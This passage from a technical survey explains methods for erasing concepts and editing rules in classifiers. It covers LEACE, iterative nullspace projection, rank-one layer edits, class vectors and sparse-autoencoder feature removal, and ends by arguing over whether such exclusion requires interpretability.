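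A linear classifier trained and tested on the pictures used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new pictures, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. So an owner learns very little from a linear probe that finds nothing after LEACE, especially if the probe used the same pictures as LEACE.

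These were attributes rather than classes, but there is no obvious reason for classes to be harder to recover. A network probably encodes a class it was trained to predict at least as strongly as an attribute it was never trained to predict.

Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure partly because networks seem to encode many features linearly. They also doubt that anything better is available. Earlier researchers had built nonlinear erasers using mathematical functions called kernels, but found that an eraser fitted with one kernel did not work well against other kernels. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and leave everything else intact without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

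A network trained with linear erasure in place might learn to encode the erased concept nonlinearly, a form that linear erasure does not remove.

### Later layers can rebuild the class

A network's later layers are nonlinear, so a class erased at one layer can become linearly readable again at the next. After LEACE, the first feature is 0.5 for cats, 2 for wolves and 3.5 for dogs. Suppose one neuron in the next layer outputs how far this feature is above 2, another outputs how far it is below 2, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their sum is 1.5 for cats and dogs and 0 for wolves, so a linear classifier can find the wolves again.

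In a related test, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, a language model, one layer at a time. Erasing it at any layer before the eighth only mildly reduced BERT's ability to predict missing words, and the largest effect came at layer 11. Later layers may have rebuilt what the early edits removed, or BERT may not have used the information in its early layers.

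The LEACE paper introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original network would not work reliably, because each edit changes the input to later layers. The procedure therefore fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited features on, and fits the next eraser to the resulting features at the next layer.

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" reports the effect of removing part-of-speech information from seven language models, measured as loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information in particular. Full-rank SAL, a related method that does not adjust for correlations between features,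 raised the loss to 3.24.

The experiment shows that part-of-speech information can be erased at every layer, and that the models had relied heavily on it. This is weak evidence about removing a single class, because parts of speech matter for almost every word. Belrose and colleagues say that this kind of erasure still needs to be tested on much narrower concepts.

### Damage to whatever goes with the class

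Projection can also remove too much. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to find the concept, projects out the direction it used, and repeats. The classifier uses any feature that helps its predictions, including features that are only correlated with the concept. Belrose and colleagues report that Kumar, Tan and Sharma found in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that INLP damages useful parts of the representation unrelated to the concept.

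When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, but it still does damage when the concept is correlated with something the owner wants to keep.

He and colleagues demonstrate this with 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to keep the information needed to detect a collapsed lung but remove information about whether a chest tube was present, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of those without.

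A score that averages 1 for pictures of a collapsed lung and 0 for all other pictures, with or without a tube, would average 0.88 over the pictures with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. LEACE requires those two averages to be equal. One way to equalize them is to lower the score of every picture with a tube by 0.77. Collapsed lungs with a tube would then average 0.23, close to the average of 0 for healthy lungs without one.

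Something like this happened with features from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. Here TC-LEACE is a modified method that He and colleagues propose, and all the figures are AUROCs:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among pictures with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

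LEACE made the linear classifier for the diagnosis much worse, but the tube was still fairly easy to detect. The classifier's score for telling treated collapsed lungs from lungs with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

He and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, no edit can equalise the tube's means both over all pictures and within each diagnosis without removing the linear signal for the diagnosis. TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) therefore equalises the means only among pictures with the same diagnosis, and allows the features to reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does.

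That recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost, without making the tube detectably easier to find within a diagnosis. It was no better than LEACE at stopping nonlinear classifiers. On the celebrity photographs, the benefit appeared mainly for strongly correlated attributes, and across all 85 pairs it was too uncertain to pass the statistical test He and colleagues had set in advance.

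Their solution does not apply directly to removing wolves, because it needs pictures with and without the unwanted attribute under each label, and no picture labelled "dog" shows a wolf. It is better suited to a subclass without its own label, such as Persian cats. To exclude them, the model's owner could make Persians' average features equal to those of other cats instead of those of all other animals. The edit would then not need to remove the features Persians share with tabbies, which are most of what makes either recognisable as a cat.

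## Changing one rule of the classifier, and what must be known first

Removing a rule from a classifier leaves all its labels in place. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, give the example of classifiers that label a bus in snow "snowplow" because their training data contained few vehicles other than snowplows in snowy scenes. The owner of such a classifier wants it to keep recognising both buses and snowplows, but to stop using snow as evidence that a bus is a snowplow.

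More training on the existing labels may not help. Suppose a classifier decides whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor, using the score:

score = a × job + b × gender

Here job is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and gender is 1 for women and −1 for men. A positive score means "nurse". If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, job and gender are equal for every training biography, so the score depends only on the sum a + b. Setting a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 then fits the labels as well as setting a = 1 and b = 0. But a male nurse scores −0.4 with the first pair of weights, which misclassifies him as a professor, and 1 with the second, which classifies him correctly.

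### Mapping snow to road

Santurkar and colleagues adapted their 2021 method from a technique for editing image generators. It changes how one layer responds to a concept:

1. Take a picture that contains a road, and mark where the road is.
2. Paste snow over the road to make a second version.
3. Choose a layer. Record what it receives at the marked place in the snowy version (the key, k*) and what it puts out there in the original version (the value, v*).
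4. Change the layer's weights so that the snow key produces the road value.

In the simplest case, with a linear layer, a key of length 1 and no adjustment for other keys, the new weights are:

W′ = W + (v* − W·k*)·k*ᵀ

Multiplying W′ by k* gives the required output v*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same correction times k*·k. The output for a key at right angles to k*, the snow key, doesn't change, while a white sand key with an overlap of 0.5 would get half the correction. The full method tilts the update away from keys common in other pictures, so their outputs change less.

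Santurkar and colleagues made their snowy picture from a photograph of a police van and used it to edit a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but further training on the same picture did not. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which means three fewer were classified correctly.

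They also edited CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which labelled household objects "iPod" if someone stuck a piece of paper with that word on them. Mapping the written word to a blank area corrected all of these errors. Training several layers on the same example corrected many of them but had side effects, such as making the model associate the word "iPod" with the object in the training picture.

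A larger test used artificially altered pictures, such as vehicles with wooden wheels, and three examples from one class. Editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while further training typically caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

The person making the edit had to know that snow was the problem and that the network should treat it like road, but not which neurons respond to snow. They didn't need to mark the road either, because the edits worked better when the keys and values covered the whole picture.

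Choosing which layer to edit took many examples, although the edit itself needed only one. In the larger test, Santurkar and colleagues tried different settings on a validation set of altered pictures, which included other classes, and ruled out any that lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.25 points. They reused settings from that test for the snow edit.

### Subtracting snow with a few photographs

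Kim and Do's method needs no marked region. They define a class vector as the change in a class's average features during training:

κ = average features after training − average features before training

To isolate snow, the method computes this vector for pictures of an object in snow and for ordinary pictures of the same object, then takes the difference. If the vector is (3, 2) for buses in snow and (3, 0) for other buses, the difference is (0, 2), and the edit subtracts it from the features of snowy buses.

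An owner can apply the shift while the classifier runs, limiting it to pictures whose features are similar enough to the average of the class. Alternatively, a short round of training can build the shift into the weights. Kim and Do tested both on three vision transformers, with seven classes and 20 snowy pictures per class:

| Version | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
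| Random shift | 26.2% | 16.2% | 49.7% |
| Snow subtracted while running | 69.7% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Snow subtracted in the weights | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| DirMatch | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |

The random shift made the classifiers worse, so the direction matters. The evidence that isolating snow matters is weaker, because DirMatch, which trains the features of individual snowy pictures to match those of the right class, did almost as well. The gap of 0.7 to 3.7 points is small compared with the standard deviations across classes, which were 16 to 23 points for both methods.

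The results for misleading text raise a similar doubt. After the edit, ViT-B/16 correctly labelled 98.9% of pictures with the word "iPod" added, but the original network was correct on only 75.0% of the clean versions. Cancelling the effect of the text should at best restore the clean accuracy, so the edit must have done something more. This may be because the test pictures were apparently altered copies of the photographs used for the edit.

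Class vectors can also remove a whole class. Moving a class's features back by 1.5 times its vector reduced accuracy on forgotten traffic signs to 0%, while accuracy on the other signs fell from 99.2% to 98.6%. On satellite photographs, the classifier still recognised 28.2% of the forgotten class on average when the shift was applied while it ran. These figures measure only the classifier's outputs, and a probe might still find the class.

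For the snow edit, someone had to suspect that snow was the problem and collect a few pictures of the same objects with and without it, but nobody had to interpret a feature. Any other difference between the two sets of pictures, such as the light, also becomes part of the vector.

### Reading the features of a biography classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a case where no such comparison was available. They trained a classifier on the internal representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using data that contained only male professors and female nurses, as in the example at the start of this section.

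Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a representation x as a sum of many possible features, few of them active at once:

x = f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder does not capture. In these experiments, ε accounted for 1–15% of the variation in x.

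SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and keep the influential ones.
2. Have a person look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data.

The first step produced 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a general text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

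They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. In this table, the gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal, and the last column gives accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
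| The same, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. The retraining used the original one-sided biographies, but with most of the gender information gone, the old labels were enough for the classifier to learn about professions.

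Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. They counted every entry in the model's activation vectors as a neuron, including those in the residual stream, so their result does not settle the later dispute over whether neurons are interpretable.

The person making the edit had to know what the classifier was for and recognise features irrelevant to that purpose. As Marks and colleagues say, the SHIFT procedure does not require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had built the dataset around gender and so knew what they would probably find. Someone unfamiliar with the task might have judged some of the 67 features differently.

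#### Replacing the person

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model. They labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. The final agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model tended to miss features related to a concept.

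Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, then dropped the judge from the main test. Their benchmark, which covers more than 200 sparse autoencoders, trains a probe on gender labels and removes the features that contribute most to it. It scores the result by the share of the possible improvement achieved:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

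By this formula, the human-guided edit in the table above would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automated test is fast and repeatable, but it uses the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to work without. It measures whether an autoencoder has separated gender from profession, but doesn't show whether someone without those labels could find the right features.

Most autoencoder designs scored lower on this test as their number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 and the number of removed features stayed the same. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that broad features split into narrower ones, so removing a fixed number covers less of the concept. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size.

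### One feature for graffiti

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a vision transformer had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car".

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and traced which features contributed most to the answer for a single picture. A freight-car feature near the output drew on three features in the layer before it, for graffiti, containers and wheels. The paper then removed the graffiti feature.

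They repeated this for seven classes, each time reading the circuit for one picture and then removing one feature. Overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. To check the rule, they measured how well the classifier's scores separated pictures of the real object from pictures showing only the misleading feature. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training pictures of each class reached 0.917, so reading one picture per class achieved about four fifths of that method's improvement.

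The result depended on some prior knowledge. Other researchers had already reported misleading features in these seven classes, and the pictures chosen for inspection contained those features. Someone still had to recognise which feature in the circuit represented graffiti and decide that a freight car does not need graffiti.

### Making the last layer readable beforehand

An owner who expects to edit a classifier can make part of it easier to read in advance. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, freeze the feature extractor and train a new head that uses few features per class. They add a penalty to the training loss:

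λ × [(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)]

The second sum pushes unhelpful weights all the way to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features in use, and α sets the balance between the two sums.

An ordinary ResNet-50 head can use all 2,048 features for every class. A sparse head that used only 20 to 30 features per class reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 74.03% to 72.24%. Wong and colleagues showed people visualisations of five features that a head used for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the model would score highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the ordinary one, while guessing would give 33%.

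With so few features, a person can sometimes see which one to change. For more than 30% of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the error. The feature to remove depends on the picture and may be useful for other pictures, so one permanent change would not necessarily correct all these errors.

A sparse head also showed that an attempt to remove a rule had failed. Engineers had trained Debiased-BERT, a language model, to stop treating mentions of groups such as religions as signs of a toxic comment. Wong and colleagues found that it now treated them as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the model with the sparse head label 74.4% of them non-toxic. With its ordinary head, the model mislabelled 62.2% of the same comments, although the problem was hard to see from that head.

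Sparse heads make only the classifier's last step readable. A person still has to work out what each remaining feature responds to, and a feature that responds to both snow and other bright surfaces will still respond to both.

### What an edit requires someone to know

These methods need different amounts of human input, but any edit to a rule can fail in the same five places.

The edit has to be made at a suitable layer. In the freight-car example, removing the feature near the output would remove the class itself, while removing the graffiti feature one layer earlier would remove only one reason for the answer. Features in early layers may be too general, and those in the middle layers are often hard to interpret. The people who labelled features in the vision transformers found some in the middle layers that responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

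A person or procedure also has to find the right features there, and sparse autoencoders do not give a unique answer. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image network, changing only the random starting point. Li paired each feature with its closest match in another autoencoder, removed each separately, and compared the effects on the network's output. Li counted the effects as alike if they differed by at most half the size of the first feature's effect.

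Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of a picture. A feature whose match fails may still be useful for editing, but an owner should not assume that another training run would have found the same one.

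An edit can also harm other classes that use the same feature. Santurkar and colleagues found that altering the grass in pictures lowered accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but had no effect on collies. An edit that made the network ignore grass would therefore damage its recognition of croquet balls but not of collies. Overall accuracy could again hide the damage, because the loss of 0.1 points after the graffiti edits amounts to about 50 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is as many as the set has for each class.

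Even if the feature is correctly identified, the network may give the same answer using other evidence. When Wong and colleagues removed the ten features with the largest weights for each class, an ordinary ImageNet head still had 55.22% accuracy, while the sparse head fell to 10.84%. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem in an aircraft classifier, where the evidence was spread over several features and parts of the picture. Removing one selected feature everywhere in a picture lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average, and removing it only where it was strongest lowered the logit by 0.007.

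Finally, someone has to know which examples the concept covers. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. This happens because a sparse autoencoder learns to keep as few features active as possible. If it has a feature for snowy forests, it can switch off its general snow feature whenever the snowy-forest feature is active. An owner who removed the general feature would then leave the rule in place for snowy forests, and the pictures that activate the general feature would not reveal the gap.

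### Does algorithmic exclusion need interpretability?

Algorithmic exclusion means making the model's own computation leave something out. The case that it requires interpretability can be set out as follows:

1. Labels constrain a model's behaviour only through examples.
2. A targeted edit needs a target inside the network.
3. Someone has to identify that target by what it means.
4. Such identification is often unavailable.

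If the first premise is true, relabelling cannot guarantee exclusion. Editing the model requires interpretability if the second and third are true, and is often infeasible if the fourth is true.

#### Labels and examples

The first premise is true of the training loss, which only compares the model's answers to particular examples with their labels. In the nurse and professor data, no amount of training on the labels can favour one pair of weights over the other. Debiased-BERT shows that training against one unwanted rule can produce the opposite rule.

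But relabelling is limited here only to the extent that the available examples are. When the training data included male nurses and female professors, ordinary training reached 93.0%, almost the same as SHIFT after retraining. An owner who can collect the missing combinations may not need to edit the model. This limit matters most when those combinations are rare, expensive to collect, or unknown to the owner.

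#### A target inside the network

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since an edit has to change something. But an owner can choose a goal for the representation and use training to find the weights, as with a class-mean head.

Retraining without the class requires no internal target, though it may leave the class easy to separate. The premise therefore holds for edits to an existing model if a "target" can be a property of the representation, such as equal class averages, as well as a particular neuron or direction.

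#### Meaning or examples

The third premise is the weakest as written, because if the target can be found from examples, it seems unnecessary to know what it means. Class vectors locate a direction by comparing groups of pictures, and LEACE locates one from labels, both without anyone interpreting a feature. The automated test in *SAEBench* uses a probe to select interpretable features.

Examples cannot separate a concept from something that always accompanies it. Suppose snow adds (1, 0) to a picture's features, a grey sky adds (0, 1), and every snowy picture has a grey sky. The difference between the average snowy picture and the average clear one is then (1, 1). With more pictures of the same kind, we could estimate (1, 1) more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which part is snow.

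The correlated feature need not always appear with the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof applies to classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

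For instance, let the first of two features represent gender and the second profession:

| Group | Features | Score from gender alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male professors | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| Female professors | (4, −1) | 4 | 2.12 |
| Male nurses | (−4, 1) | −4 | −2.12 |

A probe for gender that used only the first feature would classify everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that gives both features a weight of 0.71 also classifies everyone correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. If the owner then projects out the direction this probe uses, female nurses and male professors all move to (0, 0), which removes the information about their profession as well as their gender.

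Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on language inference, sentiment, mentions in tweets and artificial data. The method did more damage to the classifier as the correlation between the concept and the main task increased, until the classifier did no better than chance. Training a network against a probe, another common method, failed to remove all the features of the concept.

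This reply is also limited, because an owner who has photographs of snow under a blue sky can use them to separate snow from sky, at least when comparing pictures with the same kind of sky. The conditional version of LEACE protected the diagnosis of a collapsed lung in this way. Better examples can therefore achieve what the third premise attributes to meaning.

Interpreting a feature also relies on examples. Marks and colleagues decided what their features meant by reading passages from a general text collection, which includes women who are not nurses and men who are not professors. Interpretation helped because those passages needed no labels and did not have to come from the task, so a person could use variation that the training data lacked.

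A weaker form of the third premise is easier to defend. Someone has to supply information that separates the target from its companions, either as suitable examples or as a judgement about what features mean. Interpretability is necessary only when suitable examples are missing, and without them the edit is hard to check. Marks and colleagues had kept a balanced set of biographies for testing, so they could show that SHIFT had worked. An owner with biographies of only male professors and female nurses could have made the same edit, but could not have measured its effect on a male nurse.

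#### How often the target can be identified

The fourth premise was easier to defend when SHIFT appeared. Researchers have since labelled about 6,600 features across three kinds of vision transformer, and tracing a circuit for one picture takes a few seconds. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 pictures. The recent evidence for readable neurons, though disputed, also counts against the claim that people usually can't interpret a network's internal parts.

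It is often unclear whether a readable feature covers the whole concept and whether another part of the network does the same job. Weakening a rule may require finding only one important feature, as with graffiti, but excluding a concept requires finding every feature that carries it. After SHIFT removed 55 features, but before retraining, the classifier's answers still matched gender 54% of the time.

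Finding a bad rule also starts with suspecting one. The researchers who edited the vision transformer knew which seven classes to examine, and Santurkar and colleagues knew that snow was causing errors. An owner who has not noticed a bad rule does not know which picture to inspect, and reading every feature for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take much more work than removing graffiti from one.
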